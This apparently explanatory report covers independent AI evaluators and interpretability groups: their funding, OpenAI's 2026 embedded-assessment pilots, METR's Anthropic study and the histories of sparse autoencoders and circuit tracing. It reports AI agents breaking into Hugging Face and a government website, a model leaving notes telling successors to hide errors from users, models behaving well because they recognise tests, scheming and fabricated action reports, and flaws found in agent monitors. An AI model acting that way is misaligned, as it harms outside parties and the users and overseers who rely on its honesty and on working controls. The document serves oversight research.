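### Customers or donors

Customers can free an organisation from dependence on a few foundations. Coefficient Giving, for example, has funded Resolution, Apollo and EleutherAI, so a change in its priorities could hurt several groups at once. A company with 20 customers who pay equal amounts loses 5% of its income when one leaves. Investors have given Goodfire similar independence. It raised $150 million in February, so it could afford to pass up OpenAI's money in the summer, which would be harder for a small group that depends on grants.

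Charging labs can also be fairer. FAR.AI, a nonprofit, explains in *We are committed to transparency* that it charges private companies because its donors would otherwise be subsidising them. It offers discounts to nonprofits and public bodies.

But an organisation that tests frontier models can't have 20 equal customers, because there aren't 20 frontier labs. If it had five, it would lose a fifth of its income when one left, and that lab could also end its access. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* argues that many assessors are small and therefore at risk of depending on the companies they assess. Some of their staff may also come from those companies and own shares they can't sell yet. Apollo's rule on staff with financial interests addresses the shares, but not the small number of customers.

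Foundations have an advantage over labs as funders because they don't own the models being tested. EleutherAI's four-year grant, for example, doesn't depend on whether a lab likes its findings. This advantage may shrink if Anthropic's staff become major donors to foundations. Customers outside the labs avoid both conflicts of interest. Rakuten, which hired Goodfire to detect personal data, doesn't care whether Goodfire's research embarrasses OpenAI. But customers like Rakuten have little reason to pay anyone to look for scheming in a frontier model.

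Brundage has suggested that companies could pay into a common fund for audits, under a rule that "auditees can pay but not select". Someone else would assign the evaluators, so an evaluator wouldn't lose its next job over a critical report. He cites financial auditing, where companies pay for their own audits, as a warning. The labs would still control access to their models, so the rule would also need to guarantee evaluators access.

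The rule would be most useful if it took effect before audits become compulsory. An Illinois law, SB 315, will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits from January 2028 and publish summaries. Developers will presumably choose their own auditors, and could choose ones that also want their business, their investment or a takeover offer.

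## Outside evaluators working inside OpenAI, November 2026

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced that staff from Apollo Research, Transluce, Goodfire and METR would work inside the company to assess its models and safeguards. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that measures what frontier models can do and how dangerous they might be. OpenAI calls these arrangements embedded assessments, in which outside staff spend weeks or months at a lab with access to internal models and records. The pilots are too new to have produced findings, and Transluce's staff don't start until early December.

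### What led to the agreements

Outsiders had tested OpenAI's models for years, but OpenAI controlled what they could publish. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), assessors signed non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviewed and approved their publications. The contracts treated their own terms and the output of unreleased models as confidential. In June, METR (2026) opened its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol with a note that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post.

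Most of this testing also came late, often on the final version of a model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why that isn't enough. Some of the worst risks may arise while a lab is using a model internally, long before release, since a misaligned model could interfere with the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model and what happens after they raise an alarm. And a finished model may behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. Better interpretability would help mainly with the last problem, and the other two require evaluators to see how the lab works.

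After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI initially gave three outside investigators, two of them from METR, two days on site, according to Mother Jones. It invited them back twice, for a total of six days, or at most 18 working days between them. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, and Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, later complained about the agents' mistakes. Apollo's six people will have about 500 working days between them if they all work full-time for four months.

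METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, also tried a longer arrangement. Each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August to test the system that monitors its agents. The researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI had someone accompany them and required the laptops it lent them to stay in the building. They found several weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its live safeguards, but METR and Redwood haven't verified this, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but only a broad summary is public.

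In September, Anthropic pledged to bring in independent evaluators with employee-level access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement under which it accepted independent assessment of its safety controls. Further incidents came to light, including one in which OpenAI's agents hacked an Australian government website. California sued OpenAI around the time of the November announcement, and the state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro.

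OpenAI said the pilots supported its commitments under the accord. Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out on thezvi that the company hadn't mentioned Altman's promise, which was much stronger.

### Four assignments

Apollo's team will investigate whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the controls on themselves or on their successors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out four areas of study, which OpenAI has turned into claims for Apollo to test:

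1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and deliberate attempts to provoke subversion do not produce it.
3. Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI was using them internally.
4. If a model reasoned about subversion, someone would be able to detect it.

Apollo will publish one report on training and another on the remaining three claims. Putting the claim about training first makes sense because, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI had already found that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes during training that told future versions of itself to hide errors from users. To look for the cause, Apollo can examine code, datasets, the model's reasoning in past training runs and the rewards it received. It can also question versions of the model saved partway through training to see when a behaviour appeared.

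Claims 2 and 3 are harder to support. A search may find no subversion only because the searchers didn't try the right situation, or because the model recognised the search and behaved well in response. Records of internal use avoid the problem of artificial tests, but Apollo can review only the models and periods it has agreed with OpenAI.

Over six weeks, Transluce staff will examine how well the alignment evaluations OpenAI runs late in a model's development detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, they will have access to a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally, along with the models' unedited chain of thought and many transcripts. They can also run some of Transluce's own software and tests on the models. A second assessment of about eight weeks, with broader access,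 should follow in early 2027.

METR has the most specific target, OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date. It will look for misbehaviour during that run, including any that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. It will have access to saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records, and can set its own priorities in examining them. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitors, will go ahead only if METR and OpenAI agree on its scope.

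Goodfire will use its interpretability platform to analyse models' internals while OpenAI trains them. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who can use them to fix problems during training, but it will publish some of what it learns. Goodfire describes its access only as "deep", and Mother Jones found its terms the vaguest of the four.

### What the assessors can see and publish

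The terms have changed quickly over the past year. This table compares Apollo's and Transluce's agreements to the summer pilot at OpenAI and to METR's study at Anthropic, which ran from August to October.

| Arrangement | Length | Staff interviews | What the lab can redact | Right to say that the lab withheld something |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Three weeks | Some technical staff | Sensitive information | No |
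| METR at Anthropic | 11 weeks | About 15 employees | Any non-public information | Yes, including whether it affected the findings |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Four months | Employees whom OpenAI authorises, though Apollo can suggest names | Confidential information, but not simply because it is unfavourable | Yes |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | Employees whom OpenAI approves in advance | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Yes, if it meaningfully affected the conclusions |

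The right to disclose redactions is probably the most important improvement. Without it, readers can't tell a complete report from one that a company has cut heavily. Apollo calls this right "meta-transparency" and considers it an essential part of the agreement. Transluce will also report what further access it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which discourages OpenAI from refusing without good cause.

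Apollo faces an extra restriction on publishing what employees tell it. If an engineer mentions that a monitor was off during part of a training run, Apollo can't publish this on the engineer's word. It must either establish the gap independently, for example from logs, or ask OpenAI to confirm it through a formal attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule keeps rumours and honest mistakes out of public reports, but it also gives OpenAI some control over information that only its employees have.

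Transluce can't publish any results on internal-only models. This is a serious limitation because Apollo's argument for embedded evaluators begins with the risk from models that a lab uses internally before release. The full, unredacted report does go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions to that committee. The committee oversees OpenAI's management but is still part of OpenAI's own governance.

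Transluce and its staff take no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI provides computing, devices and office space. OpenAI vets the people Transluce sends for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some vetting is unavoidable because a lab can't let strangers read its code. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists protocols on conflict disclosures, cooling-off periods, dispute resolution and how long assessors wait before publishing.

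### A conclusion without its evidence

METR's study of Anthropic shows how these rules work in practice. To find out whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR reviewed the performance of released and unreleased models, data on computing and staffing, and employee surveys (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had been improving on benchmarks about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this, and tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, the models would be improving at roughly 1.2 times their old pace without AI.

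METR also reported seeing no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop further progress. This may be the most important conclusion, because a bottleneck is the main reason to expect the acceleration to fade. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* on thezvi. An outside expert who thinks that computing power or the time needed for experiments will soon limit progress can't check whether METR considered that possibility properly.

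METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and includes a table of which important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. That makes the redactions more harmful, since other experts might have interpreted the evidence differently.

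The public evidence supports a wide range of estimates. Lorica notes that the estimated acceleration runs from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when other labs' models are included.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said publishing what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and would show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The safety reason is plausible, but a company preparing for a stock-market listing would want to protect the same information anyway. McCandlish also said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. His agreement is weak independent confirmation, because he has seen the same evidence and faster progress may appeal to investors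 as much as it alarms safety researchers.

The access still let METR correct something the public would otherwise have believed. In its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate there was just under two, and although Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, it also called an overall figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. "Less than two" was true of that figure, but "about two" would have told readers more.

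In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic let METR publish this even though a lab may not welcome such a finding.

McCandlish says this study is separate from the embedded evaluators that Anthropic pledged in September, and that work on it began well before the pledge. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI шукає загрози у власному ШІ* reports that Anthropic gave METR employee-level access, but Lorica says METR didn't have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

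### Short of an employee's access

The main criticism of OpenAI's pilots is that they don't keep Altman's promise. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' scope was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. She argued that interviews matter because employees can point out what an outsider has missed. None of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where they could see what employees tell each other.

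The rules on Apollo's contact with OpenAI employees seem especially restrictive. If someone who isn't on OpenAI's approved list approaches Apollo's staff, the staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, so an employee worried about a safety failure would have to let OpenAI know before telling Apollo about it. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list and can seek official statements about things they learn informally. This helps Apollo reach more people, but it doesn't help an employee who wants to speak in confidence.

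OpenAI had also recently dismissed three safety researchers who were closely involved with METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. RBC-Ukraine reports that they were dismissed for passing confidential information to METR. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators. He wrote that embedded auditing works only if auditors get the same access as employees, and that OpenAI was quietly abandoning "an awkward overpromise". Another, Mikita Balesni, recalled that outside auditors were negotiating over small improvements in access during his last week. He asked colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate at all, given Altman's public commitment, and nobody had a good answer.

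The dismissed researchers are in a dispute with OpenAI, but they also saw the negotiations from the inside, and Transluce confirms their main point, saying that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz worries that the dismissals, whatever the reasons for them, will make remaining staff reluctant to speak openly to assessors. This seems likely, particularly while the rules on what staff may share are new.

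Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, replied that the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models that OpenAI's researchers use. A spokesperson added that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that OpenAI expects the relationships to deepen. AI companies also worry, with reason, that evaluators could carry proprietary information to rivals, especially if they work for several labs.

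METR's standard, published in October, is that independent researchers should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, though a lab wouldn't have to show them everything. The pilots fall short of this. Apollo's pilot does fairly well on technical material, since the team gets code, datasets, training records and intermediate models. The larger gaps are in access to people and in scope. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's assignment is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed.

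Mowshowitz's more basic objection is that none of the four assignments tests whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Apollo argued in September that a company's procedures are a risk in their own right, and the Hugging Face attack was partly a failure of containment. METR's proposed assessment of the monitors could cover some of this, but it isn't settled. A new agreement to test whether OpenAI follows its practices would probably be more useful than extending any of the existing ones by a month.

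Even so, most critics don't want the pilots cancelled. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, called them reasonable collaborations if OpenAI treats them as a first step. Apollo described its pilot in similar terms. Mother Jones was harsher, arguing that a truly independent investigation wouldn't give OpenAI the final say over much of what the assessors examine. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the terms that Apollo and Transluce published support the magazine's factual claims.

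### Which work uses interpretability

Only Goodfire's assignment clearly involves interpretability. The other three organisations will mostly examine what models write and do, along with their training data and records. Transluce may use its own software, but judging the quality of OpenAI's tests is ordinary evaluation. METR's study of the reinforcement-learning run relies on transcripts, monitoring records and new experiments with saved models.

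Among the other three evaluators, Apollo comes closest to a question for interpretability with its fourth claim, that someone could detect a model's reasoning about subversion. OpenAI's list of materials for Apollo includes written reasoning but doesn't mention activations, which Apollo had asked labs earlier in 2026 to provide. Written reasoning has already produced results that are hard to interpret. When Apollo tested GPT-5.6 Sol for OpenAI, the model wrote that it might be in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Apollo warned, according to Forkast, that the new model might recognise tests less often or just show it less.

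Activations could help separate those explanations. If the newer model recognised tests less often, a probe for test recognition should also fire less often. If the model had only stopped mentioning it, the probe's readings should stay about the same while the written remarks declined. This would address the question more directly than collecting more written reasoning, but it is difficult because the researchers would need a separate probe for each model and would have to show that the two probes were equally sensitive.

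The same problem affects the safeguards that Apollo might want to test. In 2025 Apollo and OpenAI trained o3 to read and reason about rules against scheming before it acted, which cut its rate of covert actions from 13% to 0.4%. But OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) acknowledges that the results depend on reading and trusting the model's reasoning, and that models may have behaved better because they recognised the tests. The experiment with o3's edited reasoning supports the second possibility.

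OpenAI has therefore separated the people who look inside its models from the people who report to the public about subversion. Goodfire has access that would help with Apollo's fourth claim, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. It also plans to help them improve the models during training. Critics of Goodfire's intentional design programme objected to this use of interpretability.

OpenAI could let Apollo run Goodfire's probes on the models it is already evaluating. The two companies sell competing monitors, so they might need persuading. Apollo would also need to know which probes OpenAI had used in training, because a reassuring reading from those probes would be hard to trust.

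## What independent organisations contributed, compared with labs and universities

Independent organisations have influenced interpretability mainly through methods and tools. Their published papers can be compared with those from labs and universities working on the same problems at the same time. The closest comparison is on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), because an outside team and Anthropic published work on them within weeks of each other.

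### Sparse autoencoders, autumn 2023

The outside team published first, in September 2023. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues trained SAEs on two of EleutherAI's Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. Three of the five authors listed EleutherAI, two of them alongside MATS or the Bristol AI Safety Centre. Robert Huben listed no employer, and Lee Sharkey listed Apollo, which was four months old. The three lead authors gave Gmail addresses, and the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), Open Philanthropy and MATS supported the team.

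GPT-4 described the features found by sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and each description was scored by how well a model could use it to predict when the feature was active. SAE features scored higher on average than neurons, random directions and the patterns found by two standard statistical methods. The advantage shrank in later layers and had almost disappeared by the last one.

They also tested whether the features affected the output. Given a sentence in which Alice and Bob go to a shop and Alice hands over a snack, the model predicts that Bob receives it. The researchers recorded the features from a second version with Vanessa in Bob's place, copied a few of them into the first run, and measured how far the prediction moved towards Vanessa. They needed to change fewer SAE features than statistical components to get the same effect.

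Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) followed on 4 October, with 24 authors, all from the company. They studied a much smaller model, with a single layer and 512 neurons, in much more detail. They trained their SAEs on 8 billion activations, over a thousand times as many as Cunningham and colleagues used for the Vanessa experiment. The main analysis covered 4,096 features, and the largest dictionary had 131,072. They showed feature splitting by comparing dictionaries of different sizes.

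Both teams built on earlier work. Neuroscientists had developed sparse coding in the 1990s, and Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2021 study that had already applied dictionary learning to a language model. Anthropic's 2022 work on superposition had prompted several outside researchers, including Sharkey, to try sparse autoencoders, and Bricken and colleagues credit their reports. Both papers also relied on EleutherAI's work. Anthropic trained its small model on the Pile, EleutherAI's text dataset.

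Anthropic had been working on the problem since 2022 and would almost certainly have published without the outside paper. Outside researchers with no stake in Anthropic's approach independently confirmed the findings on models anyone could download. Anthropic had the staff and computing power to study one example thoroughly, and by mid-2024 labs had trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on models of commercial size.

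Anthropic also reported a failure. It had tried to build models without superposition, so that researchers could read the neurons directly, by forcing very few neurons to be active at once. The neurons still had several meanings. Bricken and colleagues explain this with one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common features, A to D, each of which calls for a different next word. If the neuron fires only for A, the model gets A right and has to guess among three words the rest of the time. If it fires for A and B, the model always guesses between two:

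A only: ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82  A and B: ln 2 ≈ 0.69

The second loss is lower, so training favours the neuron with two meanings even though nothing is overlapping.

### Circuit tracing

An SAE identifies which features are active but not how they influence each other. In 2025 Anthropic published circuit tracing, a method that graphs these influences on a single prompt. It uses transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input.

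The software first replaces each layer's block of neurons with a transcoder and adds an error term for whatever the transcoder gets wrong. The new model therefore behaves exactly like the original, but only on that prompt. The software then holds the attention patterns fixed. Everything left is simple addition, so the input to any feature is the sum of contributions from earlier ones:

contribution of s to t = zₛ × (dₛ · J · eₜ)

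zₛ is the strength of the earlier feature, dₛ is the pattern it writes, J is the effect of the layers in between, and eₜ is the pattern the later feature reads.

Researchers traced how Google's Gemma 2 2B responds to the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". Suppose the feature for saying "Austin" receives 1.6 from features for Texas, 0.7 directly from Dallas, 0.3 from "capital" and 0.4 from error terms, a total of 3.0 (these figures are invented). According to the graph, suppressing the Texas features would cut the total to 1.4, and a researcher can test this by suppressing them. Nobody can interpret the 0.4 from error terms, and in some real graphs the error terms contribute enough to hide the circuit.

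Others had built parts of this. Cunningham and colleagues traced a small circuit for closing brackets in 2023. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) used transcoders to guess what a feature in GPT-2 detected from its circuit alone, without looking at the texts that activated it. One guess was that a feature detected semicolons in academic citations. Anthropic made the calculation exact and fast, and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which nobody else could do because only Anthropic had the weights.

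People from all three sectors produced the public version of the circuit tracing tools, which Anthropic released on 29 May 2025. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote the library through the Anthropic Fellows programme, in which outside researchers work with Anthropic mentors. Hanna's home institution was the University of Amsterdam. Decode Research put the tool on Neuronpedia, and the first graphs used transcoders that Google DeepMind had published. According to *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), the library runs by default on the grant-funded TransformerLens. It handles models of up to 14 billion parameters, compared with 2 billion in earlier open tools, and needs only one prompt.

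EleutherAI released its own library. Goodfire built an internal one and used it to study how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. Some of the features Goodfire found made sense, but another promoted even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with the task.

Users made almost 5,000 graphs in the first two weeks after the release (Lin, 2025, *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*). The total had passed 7,000 by early August, so the daily rate had fallen to about a tenth of its initial level. Many of the first graphs presumably came from people trying out a new tool.

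Researchers have kept using the method, though. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) automates the slow work of grouping and labelling nodes. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to a model that reads images, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses the library to study whether models plan ahead. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces what makes a probe activate. OpenMOSS, a group at Fudan University, extended the method to the attention step, which the original holds fixed, and Neuronpedia now supports this version for a small Qwen model.

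In August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode published a joint account of what they had learned. They compared transcoder designs, including one from EleutherAI that adds a shortcut past the features. That design reproduced GPT-2's activations more accurately, but the graphs built with it were no better. Gonçalo Paulo, who had proposed the design, was a co-author.

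### How a language model adds

A university group led the work on how language models do arithmetic. In early 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark at MIT published evidence that models represent numbers as points on a helix and add them using trigonometry.

Part of the idea works like a clock with ten hours. On this clock 57 points to 7, at 252°, and 39 points to 9, at 324°. The angles add up to 576°, which is one full turn plus 216°. That points to 6, the last digit of 96. A second clock with a hundred hours shows roughly how big the answer is. A network can add two angles by multiplying their sines and cosines, because

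cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

The idea had a precedent in a toy setting. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* cites a small transformer that learned modular addition by a related method, which researchers understood only in retrospect. The MIT work found this kind of method in ordinary language models not specially trained for arithmetic.

Circuit tracing missed this structure. Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs for addition show "lookup table features" for particular combinations of numbers and no helix. They attribute this to transcoder training, which rewards keeping the information in the activations but not their geometry, so a transcoder can break a smooth curve into many separate pieces. Each graph also covers only one prompt, so it can show how a model computes 57 + 39 but not how it adds numbers in general.

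Universities are well placed to study this kind of problem, which takes a hypothesis, a model of modest size and many related prompts, but very little engineering. A company selling tools has little reason to spend months on addition. Anthropic's researchers also studied addition, but a mathematician's guess did better than the general tool they used, which was designed to find mechanisms nobody had guessed.

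### Staff and money

The organisations in the middle differ from one another in size at least as much as they differ from university groups.

| Organisation | Legal form | Size | Main sources of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI | Nonprofit since 2023 | 15 full- and part-time staff, three of them on interpretability (late 2026); revenue of $2.8 million (year not given) | Open Philanthropy, AI start-ups |
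| Apollo Research | Sponsored project, then nonprofit; public benefit corporation since January 2026 | 15 full-time staff (mid-2024) | $3.7 million from Open Philanthropy (2023–24), then venture investors |
| Transluce | Nonprofit | Sought $11 million for 2026 | Donors; about 20% earned |
| Goodfire | Public benefit corporation | $207 million raised (August 2024 to February 2026) | Lightspeed, Menlo, B Capital |
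| Resolution, including Timaeus | Nonprofit | Nearly 30 staff (August 2026); $160 million grant, partly conditional | Coefficient Giving |
| Neuronpedia | Project under a fiscal sponsor | One person doing nearly everything, who asked for $250,000 for a year (February 2024) | Open Philanthropy, LTFF, Anthropic, Manifund |
| TransformerLens | Open-source project | One main maintainer on $90,000 for a year (2024) | LTFF |

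Goodfire and Resolution have $367 million in funding between them, $310 million of it from 2026. Other interpretability start-ups are far smaller. Contrary Research lists Tilde, which had raised $8 million, and Wisent, which had raised at most £500,000 by August 2025. Individual grants are smaller still. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* counts 331 grants totalling $5.1 million, an average of about $15,000.

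Evaluation has attracted steadier funding than most interpretability work did before 2026. According to tax filings reproduced in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, METR took in $13.6 million in 2024 and spent $8.2 million, leaving a surplus that would cover about eight months of spending at the 2024 rate.

Author lists are only a rough guide to the size of a lab's team. Anthropic's 2023 SAE paper had 24 authors, more than EleutherAI's entire staff in late 2026, but some of those authors may not have worked on interpretability full-time. Total spending is even harder to compare, because a lab's interpretability researchers can use computers the company bought for other purposes.

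### Who moved where

Hoagy Cunningham, first author of the outside SAE paper, later joined Anthropic. Within two years of publishing that paper, he had co-written "On the Biology of a Large Language Model", Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku with the next method, circuit tracing. The reference list of *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) includes him as a co-author of the study.

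| Person | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Hoagy Cunningham | EleutherAI and MATS (2023) | Anthropic (by 2025) |
| Leo Gao | EleutherAI | OpenAI |
| Belinda Li | MIT, working with Transluce (2025) | MIT and Anthropic (November 2026) |
| Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq | Apollo | Goodfire (2025) |
| Atticus Geiger | Pr(AI)²R Group (January 2025) | Goodfire (by September 2026) |
| Curt Tigges | Decode Research (May 2025) | Goodfire (by September 2026) |
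| Tom McGrath | Google DeepMind (until March 2024) | Goodfire |
| Nick Cammarata | OpenAI | Goodfire |
| Joseph Bloom | Decode Research | UK AI Security Institute |
| Daniel Murfet | University of Melbourne | Timaeus, now part of Resolution |

Li led the study in which models learned to explain their own computations, and Barez and colleagues list her under both MIT and Anthropic. Goodfire's Hugging Face page lists Geiger and Tigges as members.

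The table includes only people whose careers happen to be visible, so it can't show how common each move is. It does show people moving to Goodfire from Apollo, two smaller independent groups, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Of the 15 independent authors on the 2025 review, at least three have since joined Goodfire, and McGrath was already there. Philanthropy had paid for some of these researchers' earlier work, with Open Philanthropy funding Geiger's group and donors funding much of Apollo's early interpretability research. That work produced public papers and code, but an investor-funded company now employs the people who know the methods best.

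### Do independent organisations weaken universities?

The best evidence that independent organisations draw researchers away from universities is the senior people who have moved. Murfet gave up a tenured post to work on Timaeus's theory, and Transluce's two founders came from Berkeley and MIT. A university that loses a professor also loses the doctoral students that professor would have trained.

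Researchers who join independent organisations often keep ties to universities. Manifund's page for Transluce describes Jacob Steinhardt as both its chief executive and the head of a leading safety group at Berkeley. This leaves him less time for his students, but they may get better access to models and computing through him. Hanna kept his Amsterdam affiliation while he built the circuit-tracing library, and Li's study was a joint project with MIT.

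These organisations also hire few people. Most new PhDs go into industry, so a student who joins EleutherAI or Resolution would probably have gone to a company otherwise. Resolution prefers experienced recruits, so it will mostly compete with universities for senior staff. That could hurt universities as Resolution grows, since few of them have more than a handful of senior interpretability researchers.

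Universities benefit from the tools. The circuit-tracing library runs on Google's free Colab service, and Neuronpedia makes graphs for people with no computing resources of their own. Foundations also fund both university and independent researchers. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open library for training the transcoders that circuit tracing needs, acknowledges Germany's research ministry and the Tübingen AI Center alongside Schmidt Sciences and Coefficient Giving. The claim that independent organisations weaken universities therefore looks poorly supported for now. Recruitment by the labs is much more likely to harm universities.

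### Do they mainly supply the labs?

Independent interpretability work has several ties to the labs. Cunningham, Gao and Li all joined labs, and OpenAI discussed buying Goodfire. Neuronpedia lists Anthropic among its supporters, and Lin based the site's format for uploaded graphs on Anthropic's. Lab staff also influence small grants. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind is listed as a Manifund regrantor with a budget of $350,000, enough to pay several independent researchers for a year.

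Charitable stipends let labs leave the early risks of research to others. A charity funds someone to try an idea, and a lab can hire that person if it works, without having paid for the ideas that failed. The researcher may be happy with this, and a lab can apply a method to its own models in ways outsiders can't. Still, a donor who wants a check on the labs has reason to be uneasy about paying for the labs' recruitment.

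But the histories of the two methods don't fit the supplier account neatly. With SAEs, Anthropic's theory came before the outsiders' experiments, and Anthropic was already working on dictionary learning. With circuit tracing, the lab supplied the method and the outsiders supplied the public tool. McGrath and Cammarata moved from labs to Goodfire, where Cammarata argued that neurons are easier to read than most of the field believed. Parameter decomposition has stayed outside the labs, and its developers are trying to replace the transcoders that Anthropic relies on.

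Describing independents as suppliers to the labs fits individual careers better than organisations, except for Neuronpedia's collaborations. A supplier normally has few other customers, but Goodfire has biology partners and companies adapting open models, and it reportedly turned OpenAI down partly to keep selling to several developers. EleutherAI's users are mostly people without access to the internals of a lab's models.

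### Do they have a role of their own?

Supporters of independent organisations usually point to shared tools, negative results and work across several labs' models. The case for shared tools is strong. Labs maintain software for their own models, and doctoral students get little credit for fixing someone else's library. TransformerLens, SAELens and Neuronpedia filled that gap on very small budgets, and Anthropic relied on two of them to let outsiders use circuit tracing. Anthropic could have built its own website, but it would have been odd for Google DeepMind to publish its results there. Neuronpedia can host work from both companies because it is independent of them.

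Universities build tools too. In 2025, Hanna and colleagues found several libraries for training SAEs but only one that could find feature circuits. Its lead author, Samuel Marks, had also written one of the SAE libraries. Independent organisations have mainly been better at keeping such software usable for people outside the team that built it, though they have also struggled to pay for this work.

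Negative results are weaker evidence that independent organisations add something distinctive, because labs and universities publish them too. EleutherAI reported that SAE features change with the seed, but a university group exposed the weakness of description scores, and Anthropic reported that its own attempt to eliminate superposition through model design had failed. The account of what circuit tracing misses has lab employees among its lead authors. Labs seem willing to publish the failures of a research method but are much slower to publish evidence that would make a product look bad, so Transluce's report that o3 made up actions it had not taken is a better example of what an outsider adds.

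Independent organisations can work across several labs' models, which nobody else can easily do. Anthropic can't inspect the internals of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI can't inspect those of Claude, and most university groups can inspect neither. Apollo found scheming in models from four companies, and METR has worked inside both OpenAI and Anthropic. But almost all of this cross-lab work examines what models write and do, and none of these organisations appears to have compared the internals of two labs' closed models. That comparison would be valuable because a probe for evaluation awareness that works at one lab may fail at another, and at present only each lab evaluates its own probes.
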